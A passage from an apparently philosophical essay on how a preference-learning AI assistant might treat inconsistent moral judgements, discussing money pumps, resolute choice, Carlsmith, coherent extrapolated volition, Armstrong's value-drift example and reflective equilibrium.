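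Broome argues that if any difference may go into the description of an outcome, nobody can violate transitivity, and the rule has no content. He offers two ways to limit redescription. One is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one of them to the other. The other allows any description, however fine, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing could justify a preference. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticises attempts to rescue the rules from counterexamples by describing outcomes more finely.

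Broome is right that there must be some limit. But both of his limits depend on a view about which preferences are reasonable, and that view doesn't follow from transitivity. A designer who adopted either limit would have to decide whether it is reasonable to care about looking like a coward. The philosopher James Dreier suggests asking Maurice instead. If Maurice really cares what he is turning down when he stays at home, his preferences are fine, but if he just hadn't noticed the cycle, they are irrational. Dreier would test this by having Maurice compare options he could never face together, such as going mountaineering and turning down Rome to stay at home. Mamou objects that some people with good reasons would fail this test, and that nobody should have to make so many strange comparisons to count as rational.

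Mamou's objection works against the test as a definition of rationality, but a value learner doesn't need such a definition. It can ask Maurice why he would stay at home in one case but not the other, and record his answer. The woman might likewise tell her assistant that being able to see the child makes a moral difference. The pond and the distant country would then be different cases by her own standards, and her verdicts about them would no longer conflict.

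An example in *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on LessWrong, shows that some cycles survive even when the description of the options includes the time. A man who likes green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday, so he always wears what he likes. In a second case, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green, all for next Monday. He has a ticket for a red shirt, trades it for a yellow one, trades that for a green one, and pays $1 to get his red ticket back. If he cares only about his money and the colour of his shirt each day, he is worse off by his own standards than if he had made no trades.

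A cycle can also be a mistake. *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that error is the best explanation for any particular case of seemingly intransitive moral intuitions. It predicts that if random people compared pairs of random charities, foods or films, a model of mostly transitive preferences plus mistakes would account for the cycles. So a learner has reason to suspect a mistake when it finds a cycle in someone's film preferences. The argument is less helpful with the three worlds, where people can give a reason for each preference and will repeat it when asked to check.

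### The dean's three contracts

The most popular argument against cyclic preferences is that they cost money. Gustafsson's book opens in 1955 with a man who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The man prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case he gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean takes a bribe for each change of contract:

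1. The man pays $20 to swap A for C.
2. He pays $20 to swap C for B.
3. He pays $20 to swap B for A.

He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean is offering him contract C again. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

A man who knew about all three offers in advance could protect himself by thinking ahead. He would see that if he held B, he would pay to get A back. Swapping C for B would therefore leave him with A and $60 less, and he would rather keep C. So he would pay the first $20, refuse the second offer, and leave with a contract he prefers to the one he came in with.

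Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, address this defence, and Gustafsson's book covers much of the same material. In the book's improved version, the dean first asks for $20 to make no further offers. If the man refuses, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer a free swap of A for C, and then stop.

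The man reasons backwards from the last offer, which he would accept because he prefers C to A. So when the dean offers him B, he is really choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the start, then, he is really choosing between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B, so he pays if he prefers A to B by more than $20. He pays because he looks ahead, even though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. With a longer series of offers and a small payment at each step, Gustafsson raises the total above $1 million.

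The argument needs several premises, which in plain words are roughly these:

1. Someone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it.
2. People who have chosen rationally so far will go on doing so, and they take this into account when they plan.
3. Only the options that are still open matter to a choice. What someone could have had earlier doesn't.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
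5. The series of offers is possible.
6. If certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson also assumes that the man's preferences stay the same throughout, and that he knows exactly what the dean is going to do.

Violating independence also exposes someone to a money pump. Suppose the man who broke that rule has a ticket with a one-in-three chance of $3 million. He has a two-in-three chance of getting through the first stage of the draw, and then an even chance of winning the prize in the second. A dealer asks for a small fee to leave him alone. If he refuses and gets through the first stage, the dealer will offer him a certain $1 million for his even chance. He knows he would accept, so refusing to pay would give him a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less than his ticket.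 He therefore pays the fee, although he could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers. This may look less foolish than what the professor does, because the man is paying to stop himself from playing safe later, much as someone might pay to have the biscuits locked away.

### Sticking to a plan

The professor could decide to keep contract A and refuse whatever the dean offers. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this approach resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. Carlsmith imagines a defender of intransitive preferences who does something similar. When she foresees a money pump, she picks the option she would choose if all of them were available at once, and sticks to it.

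Gustafsson asks what happens when the dean makes his last offer and the professor still prefers C to A. If the professor refuses, he acts against his own preference. If making the plan has changed his preference, he can avoid the pump only by giving up his cyclic preferences, as the argument recommended. He might also have a second-order preference for sticking to his plans. Gustafsson answers that such a preference belongs with everything else the professor cares about, and that caring about an old plan for its own sake is irrational. His reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost.

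Carlsmith isn't convinced that it is irrational to keep a commitment when one's later preferences go against it. He mentions Parfit's Hitchhiker, a case in which a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if he believes the man will pay him once they reach town. By then the man will have no selfish reason to pay, but if the driver can tell that he wouldn't, the driver will leave him to die. People who can keep such commitments do better than people who can't, which is some reason to doubt that only the options still open should matter.

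*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* raises a different worry, that people may not be psychologically able to be resolute. This matters less for an AI assistant that trades on someone's behalf. Its designers can give it a rule against paying for anything its client could have kept for free, without changing the client's preferences.

### What it costs to break a cycle

Carlsmith also doubts that money pumps come up often enough to matter. A real pump has to bring someone back to where they started, with less money and without having learned anything important. Someone who pays to swap a circus ticket for an opera ticket, then hears that the star singer is ill and pays to swap back, has gone in a circle for a good reason. He suggests that practising public speaking might do more to make someone richer than removing a cycle from their ethics.

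Gustafsson thinks the rarity of pumps is irrelevant because whether someone is rational can't depend on which situations they happen to meet, which is the sixth premise above. He isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. This is consistent, but it gives up most of what made the argument attractive. As Carlsmith describes it, the argument is meant to persuade even people who don't care about rationality, since they still want to keep their money. If the professor will never meet such a dean, he loses nothing, and the argument can persuade him only if he cares about being rational for its own sake.

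Carlsmith's more important objection is that "coherence isn't free". Whichever option the professor settles on, he goes against one of his preferences. If he keeps A, he goes against his preference for C over A; if he stops at C, B over C; and if he stops at B, A over B. He has a reason for each of these preferences, and he may care about each of them more than about $60. He could make his preferences consistent in many ways, and he would like the extra $60 under any of them, so the money doesn't help him choose between them.

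The objection is weaker when all three contracts are on the desk. The professor will then go against one of his preferences whatever he does, so he loses little by dropping that preference. The loss is clearer when there are only two options. In the example of the three worlds, someone who gave up preferring A to Z would have to choose the lizard farm over the wonderful lives if those were the only options.

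Some structural requirements also go beyond ruling out cycles. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity relies on completeness, the rule that for any two options, a person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people with gaps in their preferences can avoid exploitation by never accepting an offer they like less than one they have already turned down. They also warn that an AI system with a complete ranking might steer someone towards a particular career before the person has formed a preference about it.

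### An argument without a dealer

Carlsmith thinks there are better arguments for transitivity than money pumps. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. Apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes, so the first lottery seems better. But grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears, so the second seems better. To follow these preferences, the person would have to choose each lottery over the other, which is impossible.

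Carlsmith based this on a principle of stochastic dominance, and later added a note saying he had misstated it. Under his version, lottery B is better than lottery A if, for every outcome of A, B offers something better with at least the same probability. Suppose A pays $1 or $2 and B pays $3 or nothing, each with equal chances. B passes this test even though it pays nothing half the time, because the test counts the $3 twice, once against each of A's prizes.

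The fruit example still works if each prize counts only once. Suppose the same coin toss decides both lotteries, and a lottery is better if it gives a better prize whichever way the coin lands. Suppose also that swapping the prizes between heads and tails makes no difference, as long as the chances stay the same. Each fruit lottery is then better than the other. Gustafsson uses a principle like the first assumption in one of his arguments for transitivity.

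This argument is better than the money pump in one respect, because it needs no dean and no unlikely series of offers. It turns a cycle into a literal inconsistency, but only for people who accept both assumptions, and someone willing to give up transitivity may give up one of them. *Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than* (Goodrich 2016) concludes that people who reject transitivity have a plausible reply to a related dominance argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

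### What a learner can take for granted

A learner can treat the ban on literal inconsistency as fixed whenever it acts. The woman's assistant can't both order the suit and not order it, and this would be true even if she had no desire for coherence. But the ban doesn't determine which of her claims the assistant should set aside, or require it to delete any of them from its records.

Designers can also protect an assistant's own trading from money pumps without changing its client's preferences. They would need an additional reason to rewrite one of her preferences to make them transitive, such as her accepting the dominance argument or saying that one of the preferences was a mistake. The same applies to independence, and even more to completeness, because the client may not yet have a preference for the assistant to record.

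Whether two cases are alike depends on which differences matter, and the assistant should learn this from the woman where it can. She has already given her view about the pond and the suit, but the assistant shouldn't assume that she holds the same view about, say, her own child and a stranger's.

Simplicity is useful to a learner because simple patterns often predict better than complicated ones, and the assistant has to predict what the woman would think about cases she has never considered. This reason doesn't apply to Carlsmith's anti-realist. The assistant can reasonably use a simple principle as a first guess about the remote-controlled lifeboat, but the principle's predictive value gives it no reason to overrule her when she has already judged a case and the principle doesn't fit her judgement.

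## Whether the desire for coherence has special authority

Nobody can carry out contradictory plans, but people can keep treating similar cases differently, or preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and many do so without much trouble. If they ought to stop, something must explain why, and the simplest explanation is that they want to be coherent.

Carlsmith shows that this explanation leads to a dilemma. If coherence matters because people want it, it is one want among many, and a learner should weigh it against the rest, which will sometimes outweigh it. But philosophers who find a contradiction in someone's ethics treat consistency as a condition that any acceptable view must meet. For coherence to have that much authority over a person's other wants, the authority must come from something besides the person's desire for it.

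### One want among many

Carlsmith quotes Soares as someone who seems to hold the simple view. Soares says that he has deeper feelings for the people close to him, but also cares about fairness and impartiality, and disapproves of caring more about some people "due to a trivial coincidence of time and space". He adds that he cares about resolving his inconsistencies. On this view, systematising one's values is a fine thing to want, but only some people happen to want it, just as only some people want to collect stamps.

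Suppose the woman who wants the suit gives a weight of 9 to her claim about the nearby child, 4 to her claim that she may buy the suit, and 6 to her claim that nothing important separates the two cases. Her desire for coherence has a weight of *k*. If her assistant adds up the weights of what she gets to keep, keeping all three claims comes to 19. Dropping the claim about the suit, which has the least weight, comes to 15 + *k*. So the assistant should make her consistent only if *k* is more than 4. People's wants don't come with exact weights, but the example shows how weighing differs from a hard constraint. If *k* is 3, weighing leaves her inconsistent, while an assistant that treated coherence as a constraint would still drop one of her claims.

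Carlsmith asks the same question about someone whose preferences among the three worlds run in a circle. They may well care about transitivity, but do they care enough to choose the lizard farm? He accepts that this person could treat transitivity as one value among others, but he still finds a bare preference for tidy values too "dry and thin" to set against suffering, death and joy.

That seems right about the bare preference, but Soares also disapproves of favouring people because they are nearby, which is a judgement about fairness. If he lost all interest in consistency, he could still think it unfair to neglect someone for living far away, and this judgement could still outweigh his partiality. In cases like his, people may mistakenly attribute a moral conviction's influence to the desire for coherence. A learner should check for this, because only the conviction favours a particular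 way of resolving the conflict.

The intuition that people should be consistent doesn't seem to be stronger than the intuitions in favour of justice, or different in kind. Most people would probably agree that their moral preferences ought to be consistent, and that they can trust those preferences more after a long think or a good night's sleep. But most would also say that it is wrong to torture their families, and few would call that less important than being consistent. Someone who thinks consistency has special authority could answer that people would value it more if they thought about it for longer. This answer assumes that the conclusions people reach by deliberating outrank the ones they started with, so it takes for granted the kind of special status it was meant to explain.

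### If there is a moral truth

Moral realists, who believe in an objective moral truth, can say that one of the woman's three claims must be false, without appealing to what anyone wants. Similarly, if one witness puts a man in Leeds at noon and another puts him in Cardiff, a detective can conclude that somebody is wrong without having any desire for consistency.

Moral realism would give coherence real authority, and Carlsmith's realist friends say that if they gave up realism, they would also give up their commitment to consistency and transitivity. They would much prefer a world of wonderful lives to one with a vast number of slightly happy lizards, but they believe that morality favours the lizards. One friend takes the argument about the drowning child very seriously but says he wouldn't if he were an anti-realist. Carlsmith assumes that the friend would then just buy the suit instead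 of donating the money to save a distant child, without bothering to claim that distance matters.

Even for a realist, becoming consistent can make things worse. Suppose that exactly one of the woman's three claims is false, so she has one false belief while she holds them all. Any two of the claims imply that the third is false, so she has to deny one to become consistent. If she denies the false one, she has no false beliefs left. If she denies a true one, she has two false beliefs, because she has kept the false claim and also rejected a true one. If *p* is her chance of choosing correctly, she will have 2(1 − *p*) false beliefs on average, which is less than one only when *p* is more than a half. Choosing at random gives her a one-in-three chance, and an average of 1⅓ false beliefs. A realist who cares only about the truth should therefore want the assistant to leave her claims alone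 until it has good evidence about which one is false.

People who doubt that there is a moral truth could borrow part of the realist's answer. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argues that anti-realists should do ethics because they might be wrong about realism. This gives them a reason to care about consistency, but someone who thinks realism very unlikely will presumably give that reason little weight, and will still have to weigh the desire for coherence against particular judgements. Another reader points out that people with conflicting desires need shared rules that are fairly simple and apply to everyone. For example, two people who each enjoy stealing and hate being robbed will have to settle on a less convenient rule. That is a good argument for coherent laws, but the same reader says that nobody has to take part in making them, and the woman can live peacefully with her neighbours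 without settling her views about distant children.

### Refusing to follow the argument

Some people would rather give up a principle than accept what it implies. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander on the Repugnant Conclusion, from his review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that for any world of wonderful lives, a world containing only lives barely worth living would be better if it had enough of them.

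Alexander compares the argument to a mugging in which a philosopher demands his wallet. Alexander refuses, but agrees that drowning kittens is worse than petting them. The philosopher then proves that anyone who believes this and keeps his wallet must give all the value in the world to geese. Alexander says that if his commitments turn out to imply that seagulls should peck out his eyes, he "will just not do that" and will switch to other axioms, and that he can always keep his world of five billion extremely happy people.

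He rejects the idea that when a principle and a verdict conflict, the verdict must be given up. He isn't asking to be inconsistent, because switching to other axioms is also a way to restore consistency. In a later piece he admits that he was doing philosophy like everyone else. As an anti-realist, he thinks he is entitled to build his ethics around avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, and he would rather leave that part of his ethics vague until someone finds rules that fit his intuitions better.

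Carlsmith sympathises with Alexander. He thinks anti-realists never have to choose the lizards if they don't want to, and he sees some sense in guarding against clever arguments one can't immediately answer. But he doubts that Alexander can stop there. Keeping the happy world settles only one comparison. Alexander has intuitions about many others, and there are proofs that no theory can satisfy certain sets of such intuitions. For instance, Alexander suggests that it is neutral or slightly bad to create people whose lives are good but below average. If it is slightly bad, creating enough of them could be worse than creating one miserable person. The rule also makes the decision to have a child depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

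Alexander's policy would be hard to give to a learner, which would need to know in advance which verdicts are exempt from argument. He has the lizards in mind, but a slaveholder could use the same policy to protect slavery. Alexander does accept that his principles bind him when the facts change, so if he thinks suffering is wrong, he has to follow the evidence about which animals suffer. Carlsmith replies that it isn't clear why even this should bind an anti-realist, who could revise the principle after seeing where it led.

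### Coherent extrapolated volition

Another possible authority is the person's own judgement under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should start by working out what humanity would want under such conditions, and act on that. People usually call the proposal CEV.

He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is really in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but that his "volition" is to have box B. To find people's volitions, the AI would model them and predict what they would want after several changes:

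- They know more. Fred learns which box contains the diamond.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week, and finds a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out of his volition.
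- They have grown up further together. The AI predicts how people would change through contact with each other, and not how each would turn out alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate people as they wish it to. Before working out what Fred wants done, it would check whether Fred wants a given desire to count. It should also interpret the results as people wish, which for Yudkowsky includes rewriting or replacing the whole procedure.

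"Coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition" refers to agreement between people. The AI would act where many people's volitions strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Yudkowsky calls conflict within one person "muddle", as when someone wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. A billion people could agree perfectly and all be muddled, for example if they all held the same three claims about the pond and the suit.

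Consistency within a person still affects the result, because muddled wishes count for less. Yudkowsky thinks that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. The woman would then have less say about distant children than someone who had settled the question either way. Under this rule, she would lose influence even if she had no wish to be consistent. Before publishing, Yudkowsky decided that the rule might not belong in the starting procedure, and he warned that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

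People's own desire for coherence matters when the AI asks which desires they want it to count. The AI would presumably ignore the woman's judgements that conflict with her principles if she wanted it to, and leave the conflicts in place if she preferred that. It therefore applies her second-order desires first, and they can remove an ordinary desire before anyone has weighed it. Watson's objection applies here, because a second-order desire is still a desire. Yudkowsky says that the AI must ask this question early, but he gives little reason to give the answer so much power.

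It doesn't help to say that an idealised version of the woman would approve of coherence. Yudkowsky himself points out that nobody can decide what "flongy" means by asking what they would think if they were flongier. If the AI makes its model of the woman coherent and then finds that the modelled woman approves of coherence, the AI has learned nothing. If it only gives her more facts and time, she may not become coherent, since she could know everything about ponds and charities and still not know which claim to give up. Carlsmith suspects that appeals to CEV often hide this problem by assuming that people already have a consistent set of values that only needs to be computed.

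Yudkowsky thinks a human helper acting on someone's volition shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". An AI could go further, but when its reasons are incomprehensible to people, it should be much slower to do something than to stop something. If people's distant future selves would probably place huge value on cheesecake, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's lives with cheesecake, though it might stop people from destroying what there is. If a young AI finds too much muddle or unpredictability, it should leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut down. This suggests that the woman's assistant should ask before it sends her money anywhere.

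### One endorsed step at a time

A more cautious defender of CEV need not give coherence special authority. People could list the changes they might make to their own minds, start with those that look good from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep, and work slowly towards the riskier and less reversible ones. They would take a step towards consistency only if they endorsed it, and could refuse a clever argument with a horrifying conclusion. They could even keep a copy of their earlier self, consult it along the way, and let it veto what they had become, though they might still end up very far from where they started.

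This method gives coherence only as much authority as people give it. Some consistency is still necessary, because a preference for tea over coffee means nothing if the same person also prefers coffee to tea in the same sense. But the method relies on people endorsing each step, and they might endorse every step in a series that ends badly.

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines this happening to himself:

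1. He wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Having become more altruistic, he makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. He wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
4. The boundary of sentience seems unclear and arbitrary, so he extends his concern to all living things.
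5. Viruses blur the boundary between living and non-living things, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Anything might be beautiful to the right observer, so he values everything.
7. Animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

The sequence starts with altruism, but much of it comes from something like the desire for coherence. At the third, fourth and fifth steps, Armstrong removes a distinction that he can't defend, as people do when they want to treat like cases alike.

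He thinks this drift is possible but not inevitable. He doesn't count it in the final values' favor that they developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept any values. Someone might object that he would have chosen every step freely. He answers that now he knows where the path leads, he has to change it, even if that means not wanting to be more altruistic or to know more. He wants his initial values to take precedence over his final ones when the two conflict badly.

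Yudkowsky replied under Armstrong's post with a short joke in which he shows the sequence to a young AI as an example of what CEV shouldn't do, and the AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Other readers disagreed about the step. One chose the first, arguing that "more altruism" is too vague a goal to preserve anyone's values. Another chose the last, because the earlier ones at least have reasons behind them. A third noticed that valuing everything worthwhile just means valuing everything valuable, and expected a more intelligent Armstrong to notice this too. A fourth pointed out that an unclear boundary can still matter, so Armstrong could care about creatures in proportion to how sentient they are.

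These are good criticisms of the example, and the one about unclear boundaries also counts against many real arguments for treating cases alike. But Armstrong meant the sequence only as an illustration, and tells readers who find it implausible to substitute a different drift. People partway through the sequence might not see anything wrong, even if the bad step is easy to find after seeing the ending.

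An earlier self with a veto would stop the sequence, but it could also stop improvements. One reader, nigerweiss, points out that if an AI refused any change whose later consequences a person now dislikes, a committed racist would always remain one. He suggests letting people move only two or three steps from their present values at first, with the option of changing the limit later. Another reader, Lukas Gloor, thinks the original Armstrong shouldn't get a vote on the outcome until he has gone through all the arguments. Gloor imagines a white man in the 18th century who refuses to give black people rights because women's rights would come next. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky asked whether "the past" should have "a veto over the future", and guessed that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He still considered appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded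 person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

The number of possible end points may also matter. Armstrong remarks in the comments that if people with very different values all end up in a few places, the process determines the outcome more than their values do. He imagines ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand end points, so that an average of ten billion different sets of values lead to each end point. He concludes that such a process would be "clearly flawed". A reader called gjm disagrees, because most attempts to find the best answer have few acceptable results and any number of starting points. Another reader suggests that convergence might mean there is an objective morality.

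If students who begin with different guesses all reach the same answer to a sum, that is a good sign, because the sum has a correct answer that they can check. If there is no moral truth, people's values could converge only because the process pushes everyone in one direction, as a strong wish to remove distinctions might. Convergence on a few end points is therefore a reason to examine the process, though it doesn't prove that the process has failed. Yudkowsky expected that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and he didn't much mind as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But somebody has to judge whether the place is nice, and if they use their present values, those values keep some authority over the extrapolated ones.

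### Seeing oneself whole

In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith (2023) looks for a better reason for anti-realists to do ethics than a mere preference for order or the fear of money pumps. He thinks doing ethics helps people see what they are doing with their lives and take responsibility for it.

People can be wrong about which policies are possible. Carlsmith imagines asking someone about the three worlds over four days. On each of the first three days they state one of the preferences that make up the circle, and on the fourth they say that their preferences aren't circular. Everyone likes their answers and nobody takes their money, but no one can be the kind of agent they have described. The mistake can still matter later. They might laugh at other people's views about future generations because they wrongly think they have a policy with no uncomfortable implications.

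This gives consistency some of the authority of truth without assuming a moral truth, since people can be wrong about themselves whatever morality turns out to be. It doesn't settle which preference to give up. When Carlsmith tried to look at all three worlds together without choosing, he felt freer and began to doubt a principle that had seemed obvious. That is one person's report, but it suggests that pointing out a conflict can be useful even when nobody is ready to resolve it.

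People can also misunderstand the policy they have. Carlsmith describes a slave owner who helps found a country on the principle that all men are created equal. Philosophy can show him that he doesn't treat all men equally. Carlsmith admits that this isn't yet an argument for freeing anyone, and the man could make his views consistent by giving up the principle instead. So self-knowledge can expose hypocrisy, but it gives people a reason to end slavery only when combined with some other value.

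Carlsmith's longest example concerns a person who is horrified to hear about a dog that spends months in a cramped crate. Then, while eating pork chops, they remember that farms treat pigs in much the same way, and they feel nothing. After thinking about hippos and other animals, they work out that they respond to the animals their culture happens to care about. A realist might call this a bias, because a culture's habits are unlikely to track the moral truth. But he thinks the realist then has to explain how any natural process could track such a truth. The anti-realist has a different difficulty, which is that all of a person's values have causes, so finding the cause of one isn't enough to show that the person should give it up.

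Carlsmith suggests looking again at the dog and asking what was so horrifying. If it was the suffering, the person may come to see the same thing in the pig, or they may still feel nothing. Even then, he thinks what they care about isn't settled, because they haven't decided what to do about the pork chops. If they put the pork chops down because of the pig's suffering, something in them cared about it, however cold they felt. He applies this to distance too. Someone who feels much more for a nearby child than for a distant one can decide to treat them equally, and if they really do so for the children's sake, Carlsmith thinks it is right to say they care equally about both.

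If he is right, an assistant can't find out what the woman values just by measuring her feelings and predicting where they lead. Her decision about the suit will help make one answer true, and Carlsmith says that people aren't bound even by what an idealised version of themselves would choose. The assistant can show her the pattern in her choices and help her look again at both children, but if it settles the conflict in secret, it takes the decision away from her.

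This view gives people a much better reason to examine their conflicts than a taste for tidiness does, but it doesn't give coherence automatic priority. Carlsmith says that seeing oneself whole, though worth a lot to him, isn't a hard constraint and has to be weighed against everything else people value. Velleman thinks wanting to make sense to oneself is a condition of acting at all, but Carlsmith leaves room for a person who understands their conflict, takes responsibility for it, and decides that removing it would mean giving up too much.

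## Many ways to make the same judgements coherent

Someone who decides to remove a conflict still has to choose how. The woman considering the pond and the suit holds three claims. The pond claim is that it is wrong to let the nearby child drown. The suit claim is that she may buy the suit. The likeness claim is that nothing morally important separates the two cases. She can become consistent by giving up any one of these claims, and her life afterwards will depend on which one.

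### What each repair asks of her

If she drops the pond claim, she can keep her money, but she has to accept that it is permissible to walk past a drowning child to protect one's clothes, which very few people can believe.

If she drops the suit claim, she has to give away the money she would have spent on the suit. The same reasoning applies to her next suit, her holidays and her restaurant meals, as long as the money would save a child. Singer wants this repair, which would change her life the most.

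If she drops the claim that the cases are alike, she can go on living as she does now. But she needs a difference between them that she is willing to defend, and any difference she picks has consequences for other cases. Suppose she decides that the distant child is different because many other people could help. Then she may also leave the child in the pond when a crowd is standing around doing nothing. Or suppose that what matters is seeing the child. Then she owes nothing to a child drowning on another continent until she sees a video of it.

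She could also try weakening a claim, for example by deciding that she may buy a suit once she has given away a tenth of her income. But this doesn't remove the conflict, because if the cases are alike, people who have already rescued enough children are allowed to walk past the next one, and she probably doesn't believe that.

Compromise between people also has limits. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for statements that follow from what at least one person has said and don't contradict any single statement by anyone else. They prove that such a middle ground may not exist, and that there may be more than one.

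### Dropping the weakest claim

An obvious rule is to drop the claim the person is least sure of. Suppose the woman's confidence is 0.95 in the pond claim, 0.9 in the suit claim and 0.7 in the likeness claim. Under this rule, her assistant drops the likeness claim and orders the suit.

If her numbers are probabilities, they can add up to at most 2, because at most two of the claims are true, but they add up to 2.55. One way to correct them is to treat her doubts about the three claims as independent. Before she noticed the conflict, the chance that all three were true would have been 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.6. Once she rules that out and rescales the rest, her confidence falls to 0.88 in the pond claim, 0.75 in the suit claim and 0.25 in the likeness claim. So far, the rule seems to have picked the right one.

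But the likeness claim is really several claims:

- The distance to the child makes no moral difference.
- Being able to see the child makes no moral difference.
- The presence of other people who could help makes no moral difference.
- Nothing else about the two cases makes a moral difference.

If she is equally sure of each of the four parts, and her doubts about them are independent, her confidence in each must be about 0.915, because four such numbers multiply to 0.7. The suit claim, at 0.9, is now the weakest on the list, so the assistant sends her money to a charity, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. If someone had split the likeness claim into three parts instead, each would have stood at 0.888, below the suit claim, and she would have got her suit.

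A careful learner could avoid this by adding up all the ways the likeness claim could be false. The chance that every part of it is true is then 0.25, however finely anyone divides it. But the learner would have to know how her doubts are related, and few people could tell an assistant that. If one thought makes her doubt all four parts at once, for example, she may be only 0.7 sure of each. The calculation also treats confidence as the probability that a claim is true, which makes little sense to someone who thinks moral claims are neither true nor false. For that person, 0.7 might measure how much they would mind giving the claim up, and there is no reason to multiply such numbers.

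### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually choose between repairs by a less mechanical method called reflective equilibrium. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces it to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it for logic in 1955. Goodman thought people justify a rule of inference by checking that it fits the inferences they accept, and correct an inference when it conflicts with a rule they refuse to give up. John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it in political philosophy.

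In ethics, a person works back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles, changing either until they agree. In the encyclopedia's example, many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats old and young people differently can still treat everybody the same over a whole life. Some then accept rationing by age in certain conditions, to their own surprise.

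Rawls wanted people to start from their considered judgements. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, the encyclopedia's current entry, that people make these judgements when they are reasonably well informed, aren't scared or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also allowed people to discard judgements in which they have little confidence. These restrictions could settle the woman's case before she starts to reflect. She gains from the suit claim, so a strict rule against self-interest would remove it. A strict rule about confidence might remove the likeness claim instead.

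The philosopher Joseph Raz objected to the rule about confidence, arguing that someone's doubts about a judgement make it likely to be rejected in the end but are no reason to exclude it from the start. Knight adds the example of a person with far-right commitments who also feels some attraction to equality and liberty, without much confidence in either. Reflection might have strengthened those better judgements, but the rule would exclude them before reflection began.

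Norman Daniels developed the distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, people fit principles to the judgements they already have and make only small corrections. In a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. To reach a wide equilibrium, the woman would have to look into what charities achieve, what her own moral feelings respond to, and what philosophers who disagree with Singer have said. As Rawls accepted, nobody could finish this, but people can do more or less of it.

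Critics object that the method may have many end points. According to Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls conceded that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection may affect where they end up. Scanlon replies that when two equilibria differ, people should find where the reasoning behind them diverged and ask which decision was better there. If both were equally good, both views may be justified. That is a reasonable answer about justified belief, but it won't help an assistant that has to decide whether to order the suit.

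In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) applies the method to language models and proposes that people break such ties by comparing the equilibria's explanatory power, scope and simplicity, much as scientists compare theories. But this won't break the tie for someone who doubts that there is a moral truth and so sees no reason to prefer simple theories.

The other main objection is that the method can make a prejudice coherent without removing it. Someone who thinks foreign children matter less can accept both the pond claim and the suit claim without conflict, because they don't see the cases as alike. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think people's initial confidence in a moral judgement matches how credible it is. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a person whose considered judgement is that killing at random is a duty.

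Defenders answer that a wide equilibrium exposes people to facts and arguments, including evidence about where their judgements came from, that can dislodge a prejudice. Knight compares a person who still ends up with monstrous views to a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism, whose bad results don't discredit science. The comparison is only partly convincing, because other scientists can repeat an experiment whether or not the creationist likes the result, while in reflective equilibrium an argument affects people only once they find it persuasive.

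### A formal model

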